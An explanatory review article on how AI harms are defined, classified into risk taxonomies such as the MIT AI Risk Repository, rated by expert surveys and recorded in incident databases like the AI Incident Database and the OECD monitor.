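# How AI harms are classified and measured: risk taxonomies, incident records and studies of impact

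## What counts as a harm, a risk, an incident and an impact

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen job applications, drive cars, recommend videos and answer medical questions, and they can hurt people in each role. Researchers, companies and governments study the damage in three main ways. Some draw up risk taxonomies, which are ordered sets of categories for the harms AI could do. Some record incidents, which are events that implicate an AI system in harm. Others run impact studies, which measure what changes when people or institutions start to use a system. The results are hard to convert into one another, and all three methods leave large gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks.

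Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, and writers on AI use it loosely. A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. An employer receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that scores CVs and rejects those with low scores. The tool rejects 300 of the 2,000 applicants who could do the job well.

### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is damage to people's health, rights, property or other interests, or to society or the environment. Each of the 300 candidates loses a chance at a job, and perhaps some income and confidence. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) counts any outcome "negatively affecting people and their interests". *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) restricts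 the word to damage to third parties, which would seem to exclude the employer's loss of 300 good candidates.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Suppose the tool marks down any CV with a gap in employment. That scoring rule is a hazard even when nobody is using the software. The machinery standard ISO 12100, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies to robots, places a hazardous situation between hazard and harm, in which a person comes within reach of the hazard. Here that happens when someone with a gap in her CV applies. Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, which depends on the question being asked. It could be all 10,000 applications, or only the 2,000 from qualified people if the question is about wrongful rejection, since nobody else can be wrongly rejected.

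Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, in the standard engineering definition given by *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe. Both parts depend on the surroundings as well as on the machine. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a chemical plant, which poses a greater risk of explosion in a crowded area. Similarly, the rule about employment gaps poses a modest risk if one employer uses it, but a greater one if most employers in a town buy the same tool, because an applicant with a gap then has few other places to apply.

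### Incidents and near misses

The OECD defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue whose editors work largely from press reports, also accepts alleged harms and near misses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database's guidelines cover "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment". A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a hiring tool rejects an excellent candidate but a recruiter notices and reverses the decision before the letter goes out.

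The OECD classes near misses as hazards, so its "hazard" covers events as well as sources of harm, the usual engineering meaning. The AI Incident Database counts Uber's test cars running red lights as an incident. Two organisations could therefore track the same events and publish different totals. Laws draw the line differently from both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as unsettled.

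There is a good case for recording near misses, whatever they are called, because they can expose a fault before it harms anyone. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the international rules for aviation require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II rules for banks treat them as data for managing risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

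### The counterfactual

To attribute a rejection to the tool, one has to know what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose the employer's recruiters, who used to read every CV, would also have rejected 300 of the 2,000 qualified applicants. The tool then hasn't changed how many qualified applicants are rejected. But if only 180 people appear on both lists of rejections, the tool has denied interviews to 120 applicants whom the recruiters would have interviewed, and given interviews to 120 others whom the recruiters would have rejected.

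Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, built a formal measure around this kind of case. Their own example is medical. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive in all. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are identical, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. They make up 10% of everyone treated. The formula for the harm of an action $a$, when the person's circumstances are $x$ and the outcome is $y$, is

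$$h=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome that might have followed from it, and $U$ measures how well off the person is. The formula counts only the default outcomes that would have left the person better off, and weights each loss by its probability. Expected benefit is calculated the same way from the outcomes that would have left the person worse off. The change in average welfare equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so an average can hide both. If an interview is worth 1 and a rejection 0, the hiring tool's expected harm is 120/2,000, or 0.06 per qualified applicant, and its expected benefit is the same, so the change in average welfare is zero.

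Outcome statistics alone are not enough to determine the harm term, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. An employer, unlike a doctor, can make this comparison, because recruiters can read the same 2,000 CVs without seeing the scores.

We still have to choose the default to compare against. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when asking what a medicine does, and standard clinical practice when asking whether a doctor was negligent. For the hiring tool, the default could be the old recruiters or interviewing everybody. If it is interviewing everybody, the tool has harmed all 300.

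A deeper disagreement concerns the 180 people whom the recruiters would have rejected anyway. Richens and colleagues adopt the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. On this account, the tool did not harm these applicants. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a rival family of causal accounts. In the simplest version, an event harms a person if it brings about a state of affairs and she would have been better off had that state not come about. The tool brought about the 180 rejections, and each applicant would have been better off without one, so on this account all 180 were harmed. Someone measuring the tool's net effect will usually want the comparative account, but the 180 applicants might well prefer the causal one, and more data probably could not settle the disagreement.

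### Three starting points

A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into categories. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sorts 791 measures that researchers use to evaluate AI ethics in a similar way. One measure checks whether a system gives favourable predictions to different groups at equal rates. The paper links it to a hazard, a disparate distribution of outputs, and to two kinds of possible harm. These are "allocative" harm, such as the denial of loans, and "representational" harm, such as the reinforcement of stereotypes. The hiring tool would fit the same two categories whether it had wrongly rejected 300 people or three, or had never gone on sale. A category identifies a possible harm, and its place in the list doesn't indicate how likely that harm is.

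An incident record describes what happened and to whom. An entry might describe a nurse with fifteen years' experience who was rejected within a minute of applying for a job, and might name the employer and the tool. Such an entry can prove that the harm is real, which no taxonomy can, but it gives no rate. The tool might have wrongly rejected one applicant or 300, out of any number of applications. Calculating a rate requires separate data on exposure and on how many cases go unreported. Some reports also leave it unclear whether harm occurred. When Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, they assumed the worst case in such reports. In one, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

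A researcher who measures impact compares what happened with what would have happened without the tool. Suppose a study shows that the tool cut the share of interviews going to applicants over fifty from 20% to 16%. That is an effect, and it becomes a harm only when somebody judges it to be one. Most people would call the fall age discrimination if the tool marks down long careers, but some would call it a correction if the recruiters had been favouring their former colleagues, most of whom were older. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging whether influence is ethical, describes views about what is harmful as normative and contested.

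Researchers also make a judgement earlier, when they decide what to measure. Interviews are easy to count, but months out of work, which do more harm, are not. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) treat impacts as things people construct to evaluate a system, and advise constructing them as close as possible to the actual harms.

Much confusion comes from mixing up the cause of a harm, its type and its size. When a job applicant is wrongly rejected, the cause might be the scoring rule, a cut-off that the employer set too high, or a recruiter's failure to check, and the type of harm might be lost income, a breach of equality law or distress. Any of these causes can produce any of these types of harm. In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 occurrences, and it led to financial,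 psychological and political harms. One harm can also need two causes. When false citations reached a court, the AI system had invented them and a person had failed to check them. Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies of why incidents occur from taxonomies of what harm results, and see no conflict in using both on the same event. A single list that contains both "hallucination" and "financial loss" is confusing because many incidents belong under both.

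The size of a harm is separate from its type. It depends on how badly each person is affected, how many people are affected, and whether anyone can undo the damage. "Discrimination" could mean one lost interview or the exclusion of a whole group from a trade. Severity labels provide only part of this information. In one example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rates biased output from a language model as "critical" because it may injure multiple people, but "multiple" could mean five or five million.

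### Harms without a date or a victim

Discrete harms, such as a rejection letter with a date and an addressee, suit incident records but are hard to count when they repeat. For example, 300 wrongful rejections under one scoring rule could count as 300 incidents or as one. The AI Incident Database has proposed treating such cases as "variants" of a known incident, with the same causes, similar harms and the same system. Sidhu and colleagues still list how to count them as an open question.

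Other harms build up over several years. People with gaps in their CVs might hear of the tool and stop applying, employers might come to see a gap as disqualifying, and parents might spend less time at home with a baby. Such harms have no clear start date, and many of the people who lose out never receive a rejection. Li and colleagues warn that these harms seldom reach the two databases they used, because both define an incident as a single event. They give the example of lost human creativity and critical thinking, which would take months or years to measure. A lack of database entries is therefore very weak evidence that such a harm is absent. Taxonomies can easily list cumulative harms, but establishing that one has occurred takes repeated measurement and a credible estimate of what would have happened without the AI system.

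Some real cases are hard to classify. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. There were identifiable victims, and many children went into foster care. But Paeth and colleagues, who use the case to show the limits of incident records, could not determine when the faulty algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Their other example is a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended claims of election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm, and the argument for calling it an incident rests on damage to society.

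### Who needs which answer

A developer about to release the hiring tool has no incidents to study, because nobody has used it yet. A taxonomy is the natural place to start, because it helps the developer avoid overlooking a whole kind of harm. The developer then has to estimate likelihood and severity in other ways, such as running the tool on old applications.

A regulator wants to find patterns across many employers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that pooled incident reports narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know, and help both coordinate their response. An inspector can use such reports to find a bad tool, but they are a poor guide to whether banning it would help. The regulator needs an impact study to decide that, because without the tool the employer would go back to recruiters who also turn away 300 good applicants.

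To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often claims will occur and how much they will cost. It also needs to know whether many claims will arrive together, as they might if 200 insured employers all bought the same faulty tool. The taxonomy matters to the insurer mainly for deciding which losses the policy covers.

The rejected nurse needs something narrower than any of them: what the tool did with her application, whether a person would have decided otherwise, and who is responsible. She cannot learn from an average over 2,000 applicants whether she is one of the 120 or one of the 180, but she might learn it from her own file, if the employer kept it. Paeth and colleagues caution that records of a system's inputs and outputs can be inadequate or lost, and that some facts would be unrecoverable even if a law compelled companies to report.

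## Risk taxonomies built from literature and expert judgement

By December 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, with several partners, had collected 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. The same word often meant different things in different documents. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The researchers merged the 74 classifications into one reference work, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and documented the process in enough detail to show where they had to use judgement.

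### Building the Repository

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This is looser than the engineering definition because it doesn't mention severity. They wanted broad classifications, so they left out documents about a single industry, place or kind of risk. They also left out documents that weren't in English.

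In April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for items that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Together with citation searches and early suggestions from experts, this gave 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their choices and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. They stopped when, among other conditions, the last 50 records had all been irrelevant. By then they had screened 7,945 records, leaving 9,343 unchecked. They nearly missed an important paper this way. The software had placed one of the four key papers they expected to find several thousand records further back. When they switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records.

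The database search supplied 21 of the 74 documents, following citations added 13, and experts suggested the other 40. The team sought these suggestions partly by writing to people whose work it had already included, so the collection depends to some extent on connections between researchers.

Five of the researchers then copied out every category and subcategory of risk, keeping the original wording where they could. This produced 1,725 entries, some of which overlap. For example, a document with the heading "privacy risks" and the subheading "leaking sensitive information" adds two entries, and another document may add much the same two in different words.

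The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick the existing scheme that looks most suitable, try it on a sample of entries, see what doesn't fit, change the scheme and try again. The team did this twice, because some documents classified how a risk comes about and others classified the damage it does.

For causes, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It asks whether an AI system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or independently, which gives eight pathways. The coders soon ran into trouble. They explain in the longer version of their paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), that "cause" seemed to take in intent, timing and much else, so they replaced it with "actor". "Environment" was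 supposed to describe an intention, but in practice they only used it when there was no actor at all, so they moved it. After three rounds they had a causal taxonomy with three variables:

- Entity: a human, an AI system, or other.
- Intent: intentional if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is unexpected, or other.
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment, or other.

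The domain taxonomy, which classifies risks by the type of damage, is based on a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. That earlier taxonomy has six areas. Most of the entries that didn't fit it well concerned AI systems failing or pursuing the wrong goals, security holes, or competition between developers and weak governance. The domain taxonomy makes room for these entries and has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

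| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
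| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

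A single researcher coded each entry and consulted the rest of the team on some. The team placed 1,480 entries in the causal taxonomy and 1,506 in the domain taxonomy. Most of the remaining entries were too vague or did not describe a risk.

### Coding one risk by hand

One of the documents might contain this sentence: "A hiring tool may reject qualified applicants who have gaps in their employment, because its training data included few such people." The coder must follow the wording and not guess what the author meant. The tool rejects the applicants, so the entity is AI. Nobody intends this result, so the intent is unintentional. The rejections happen once an employer is using the tool, so the timing is post-deployment.

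The domain is discrimination and toxicity, but the subdomain is harder to choose. Unfair discrimination covers unequal treatment, often on grounds such as race or gender. An employment gap isn't such a ground, though many people with gaps are mothers. Unequal performance covers systems that are less accurate for some groups, which also fits. When an entry fits several categories, the coder has to choose the most relevant one. Unequal performance is probably the better choice here because the entry mentions limited training data, but another coder could reasonably disagree. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders can apply the categories reliably, and people who code incidents face the same difficulty.

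Now suppose the sentence reads: "Developers may train hiring tools on data that leave out people with gaps in their employment." The same applicants still lose the same interviews, but two of the three causal codes change. The entity becomes human, because the coding notes give the choice of poor training data as an example of a human cause, and the timing becomes pre-deployment.

Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the coded entries to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. They suggest that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to design interventions, with training requirements for risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI. That seems too strong, since the shares depend partly on how writers phrase each risk, and a rule about training data could prevent the same harm whether a writer attributes it to the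 AI or to humans.

### Earlier schemes, and one that its makers tested on incidents

The Repository draws a good deal on work by Weidinger and colleagues. Their first list of risks, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), is the most cited document in the collection. In 2023 they distinguished three layers at which one can evaluate a system. The capability layer is what the system does on its own, such as how often a chatbot gives false medical advice. The human interaction layer is what happens when people use it, such as whether they believe the advice and act on it. The systemic impact layer is the effect on society, such as whether people stop going to the doctor. A single heading like "misinformation" can cover all three layers, but each needs different data. A laboratory can quickly test the chatbot's answers, but it can't test whether people stop going to the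 doctor.

Renee Shelby and colleagues, mostly at Google, approached the subject from social science. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), they reviewed 172 papers and identified five kinds of harm: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. The Repository's category for unequal performance closely resembles their quality-of-service harm.

All of these lists draw mainly on other researchers' work. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* argues that such taxonomies are often narrow, unclear and quickly out of date, and presents one that was also tested on real events. More than 25 volunteers drafted its categories from earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and a public collection of over 1,500 incidents and issues. Between February and April 2024, members of the group labelled the harms in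 39 incidents over nine rounds, producing more than 1,000 annotations. They used a tool to calculate how far annotators agreed on each incident, and revised the definitions where annotators disagreed.

The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, from physical to environmental, and 69 specific harms. It differs from the Repository in two useful ways. Annotators can assign several harms to one incident, so they don't have to choose between classifying a wrongful rejection as financial or psychological. They also mark each harm as actual if the sources explicitly report it, or potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. But the taxonomy had been tested on only 39 incidents, a small number for 69 categories, and only by the people who wrote the definitions.

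### From categories to legal duties

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to categories of AI. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most relevant provisions. Article 5 prohibits some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which include AI in products already covered by EU safety law and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, inform the organisations that use the system and, for most Annex III uses, register it in an EU database. Some lower-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry disclosure duties, and most other software carries few duties or none. General-purpose models have separate rules.

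Annex III of the EU AI Act includes recruitment, so a hiring tool is high-risk however many people it wrongly rejects. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it mostly assigns tiers by what a system is used for, without requiring anyone to estimate either one first. This lets developers look up their duties before there are any data. The disadvantage is that a carefully built tool and a carelessly built one start in the same tier, and any difference between them has to emerge later, in the risk management that Article 9 requires.

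The Act relies on technical standards to define what its requirements mean in practice, but Golpayegani and colleagues report that the set of standards was still incomplete after the deadline. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses, so an unchanged system can move to a different tier.

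### Impact assessments before deployment

Categories also affect decisions through impact assessments, which organisations complete before they start using a system. The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, and from some lenders and insurers. For example, a public hospital would have to do one before using such a system to screen job applications, but a private manufacturer using the same tool generally wouldn't.

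The hospital has to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often. It also has to say which groups of people the tool is likely to affect, what specific harms they might suffer, who will oversee the tool, and what the hospital will do if things go wrong. A taxonomy helps the hospital identify the harms. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and the volunteers who tested their categories on incidents offer those categories as a guide for this assessment.

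An impact assessment written before a tool is used contains forecasts, not measured impacts. For example, a hospital assessing a tool that scores job applicants might write that applicants with gaps in their employment, many of them women, face a moderate risk of unfair rejection. The tool has not yet rejected anyone, and "moderate" is so vague that almost any outcome would be compatible with it. The hospital could improve the forecast by trying the tool on last year's applications to see whom it would have turned away. The hospital still wouldn't know whether recruiters will overrule the scores in practice, or whether nurses will hear about the tool and apply elsewhere.

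A better assessment would include a testable prediction. The hospital could predict that, in its first year, the tool will reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants with gaps in their CVs. It could have recruiters read a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing the scores, and publish the result. Anyone could then compare the forecast with the measurement. Testing a prediction is a much stronger check than updating a description, which the Act requires the hospital to do when the facts change.

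### Attaching probabilities to the categories

The Repository doesn't estimate how likely or how severe any risk is. Several people who worked on it later asked experts for these estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 people from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

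To take part, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. They rated the severity of only those risks on which they said they had expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Everyone did this first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

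The five risks with the highest average severity, if nothing changes, were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
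| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops. Saeri and colleagues caution that high estimates have further to fall, so this drop may not mean that the experts think races between developers are fairly easy to slow down. The researchers also described the measures in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

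These are alarming numbers, and there are several reasons not to take them at face value.

The top five in the first column are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The intervals in the second column show how uncertain the average is, and individual answers varied more. Saeri and colleagues found that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe. The experts disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI, than about those with some history, such as cybercrime.

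The experts' estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. The scale treats a loss of $100 billion, about what a single very destructive hurricane can cost, as equivalent to a million deaths. An expert who was thinking about money could sensibly give a much higher probability than one who was thinking about deaths, and the averages combine the two. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot tests, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The next level down, "severe", still stopped at $10 billion, which left a gap between the two levels. A risk that costs $10 billion a year would fall into that gap, because its total cost would reach $50 billion by 2030.

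The choice of panel may also have affected the results, since people who study bioweapons for a living probably worry about them more than most. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the panel chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues also point out that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people who do have one. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for a far worse kind of event, with around 800 million deaths, so they can't be compared directly with the panel's figures.

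Finally, the figures cannot be added up. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 0.85$$

Nobody asked the panel for this number, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it, because the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, that would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe on the list also counted under dangerous capabilities, the overall chance would be 21.5%, the figure for that category alone. The panel's answers are therefore compatible with an overall chance anywhere from about one in five to near certainty.

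The ratings can serve as a rough guide to what to investigate first, though even for that it would be wise to ignore small differences between them. An insurer could not use them to set a price.

### The data a taxonomy needs

Building a taxonomy takes fewer resources than the other methods. It requires a set of documents, rules for including them, written definitions and a record of every revision. Testing whether the categories work also requires at least two people to code the same entries independently. The Repository didn't do this for its main coding.

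Checking whether the list is complete requires events that its makers had not seen when they wrote it. Such a check is becoming harder to arrange. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), two of the nine documents that the team added in December 2025 were based on incidents: the study of 499 incidents by Li and colleagues, and a report from MITRE, an American research organisation, on 135 incidents involving chatbots. Success in classifying those same incidents would now be weak evidence that the list is complete.

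Expert ratings need a time horizon, a severity scale and enough raters for each category. Judging whether the experts were right would also require a record of what happened by 2030, on the same scale.

### The case for taxonomies, and the objections

The best argument for taxonomies is that they can include harms that have not happened yet. A collection of past incidents could not include a market crash caused next year by a million AI agents trading with one another, but the Repository already has a category for multi-agent risks. A merged list also helps prevent omissions. The documents in the Repository covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, so a developer who relied on a typical document would miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

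Adding a risk to a list takes almost no effort, so an entry can be far-fetched. Repeating it in 20 documents doesn't make it more likely, especially if the documents draw on each other. A developer can use the list to find risks to consider, but needs other evidence to decide how much to spend on each one.

The second benefit is a shared vocabulary, and people do use this one. The experts in the Delphi study all rated the same 24 definitions. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, announces a project with MIT researchers that sorted more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they cover, among other things. Without common categories, someone would have to work out what each document meant by "harm". Small inconsistencies can still cause confusion. On the Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's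 *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons 4.3, while the journal article reverses them, so readers can't tell from the number alone which category a citation refers to.

Critics object that the categories overlap. The Repository accepts this and says that risks do span several domains. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, where a developer might simply consider age discrimination twice. It is a bigger problem when people use the categories to rank or count risks. For example, the weapons category includes both national weapons programmes and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. Splitting it in two might well have moved both halves down the experts' ranking, even if the experts' beliefs had stayed the same.

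Another objection is that taxonomies don't show how often harms occur. Slattery and colleagues agree, and say that likelihood and severity were beyond the scope of their review. The many percentages in their paper can look like frequencies, but they measure how much attention authors have paid to each subject. For example, AI welfare appears in 3% of the documents and multi-agent risks in 7%. A neglected risk could be large or small.

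The hardest objection to answer is that the authors' interests shape the list. The domain taxonomy began as a scheme from DeepMind, which builds the kind of model whose risks the scheme classifies. Of the 65 documents then in the collection, Slattery and colleagues counted 15 whose corresponding author worked in industry. DeepMind was the most common affiliation, with five. The corresponding authors came mostly from the United States, Britain, China and Germany. Two of the Repository's authors work for a company that sells evaluations of AI risk, and a large Australian bank paid for the Delphi study. In both papers, the researchers say these interests did not influence the results.

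Merging 74 documents into one database dilutes the influence of any one author, and a company that wanted to hide a risk would have to keep it out of all 74. The database also keeps the original wording, and anybody can download it and sort the entries differently. But merging offers little protection against a blind spot that most of the authors share. If few of them have ever been refused a loan by a machine or labelled violent images for a living, the harms that such people would put first may be missing from every document. Limiting the search to English makes this more likely. The volunteers who tested their categories on incidents tried to avoid the problem by recruiting openly and taking no money from companies or governments, but they drew their incidents largely from media reports, so they depended on what journalists had chosen to cover.

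## Incident databases built from news reports

Researchers who study AI incidents mostly use three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Most of the material in all three comes from news reports. Before a news story becomes an entry, somebody has to decide whether it describes an incident, whether the incident is a new one, when it happened and whom it hurt. These decisions affect every total calculated from the entries.

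### From a court filing to Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion contained AI-generated legal errors, and the filing is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate the database's rules.

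Anyone can send the database a report, its term for a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor then checks whether a specific event took place, whether there is an identifiable AI system, whether the system helped to cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge whether the system helped to cause the harm, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The motion meets these criteria because the errors entered a real proceeding, where a court and the other parties had to deal with them. If a colleague had caught them in a draft, the editors would normally have treated the matter as a product error and created no incident.

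An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It is a near miss when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore contains little evidence about built-in safeguards that work.

Next, the editor searches for an existing entry on the same incident. A second newspaper's story about the motion, or a story about a later penalty from the judge, would become another report under Incident 1558. A similar mistake by a different firm would normally get its own entry. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted more than 3,000 reports for just over 750 incidents, or about four each.

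For a new incident, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and chooses a date, in this case the day of the filing. When nobody knows when the event happened, the editor can use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article. The editor also tags the system, its developer, the organisation that used it and whoever was harmed. Sullivan & Cromwell is tagged as the user, with the broader tag "law firms" so that researchers can find similar cases. Under the guide, editors may not guess the developer, for instance from a law firm's list of clients, so the developer is often listed as unknown. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that this is true of more than a third of the incidents since 2023.

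### People and pipelines

The AIAAIC Repository also relies on people to submit and review its entries. According to Li and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis".

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software finds and classifies events in the news each day. Event Registry, a service that collects more than 150,000 news articles a day, first groups articles about the same happening into events. About 1,000 of each day's events concern AI. A small language model discards those that appear irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if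 two of its three articles describe a hazard.

Another model writes a title and summary, and labels the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. It works from three articles, chosen partly by how highly the news outlets rank in their own countries. The software then finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and the model checks whether any of them is a duplicate.

The main weakness is that the software gathers articles for only four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. If a family sued a chatbot company a year after a death, the AI Incident Database would add the lawsuit to its entry for the death, but the OECD monitor could easily count two incidents.

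The monitor also accepts a wider range of material. In mid-September 2026 the newest item on the OECD site was a study in which AI agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand. The AI Incident Database would classify such a study as an "issue", its label for a danger that has not yet led to an event.

These differences affect the totals. The numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 entries between May and July, and the roundup for the previous November to January reports 108. The OECD monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September.

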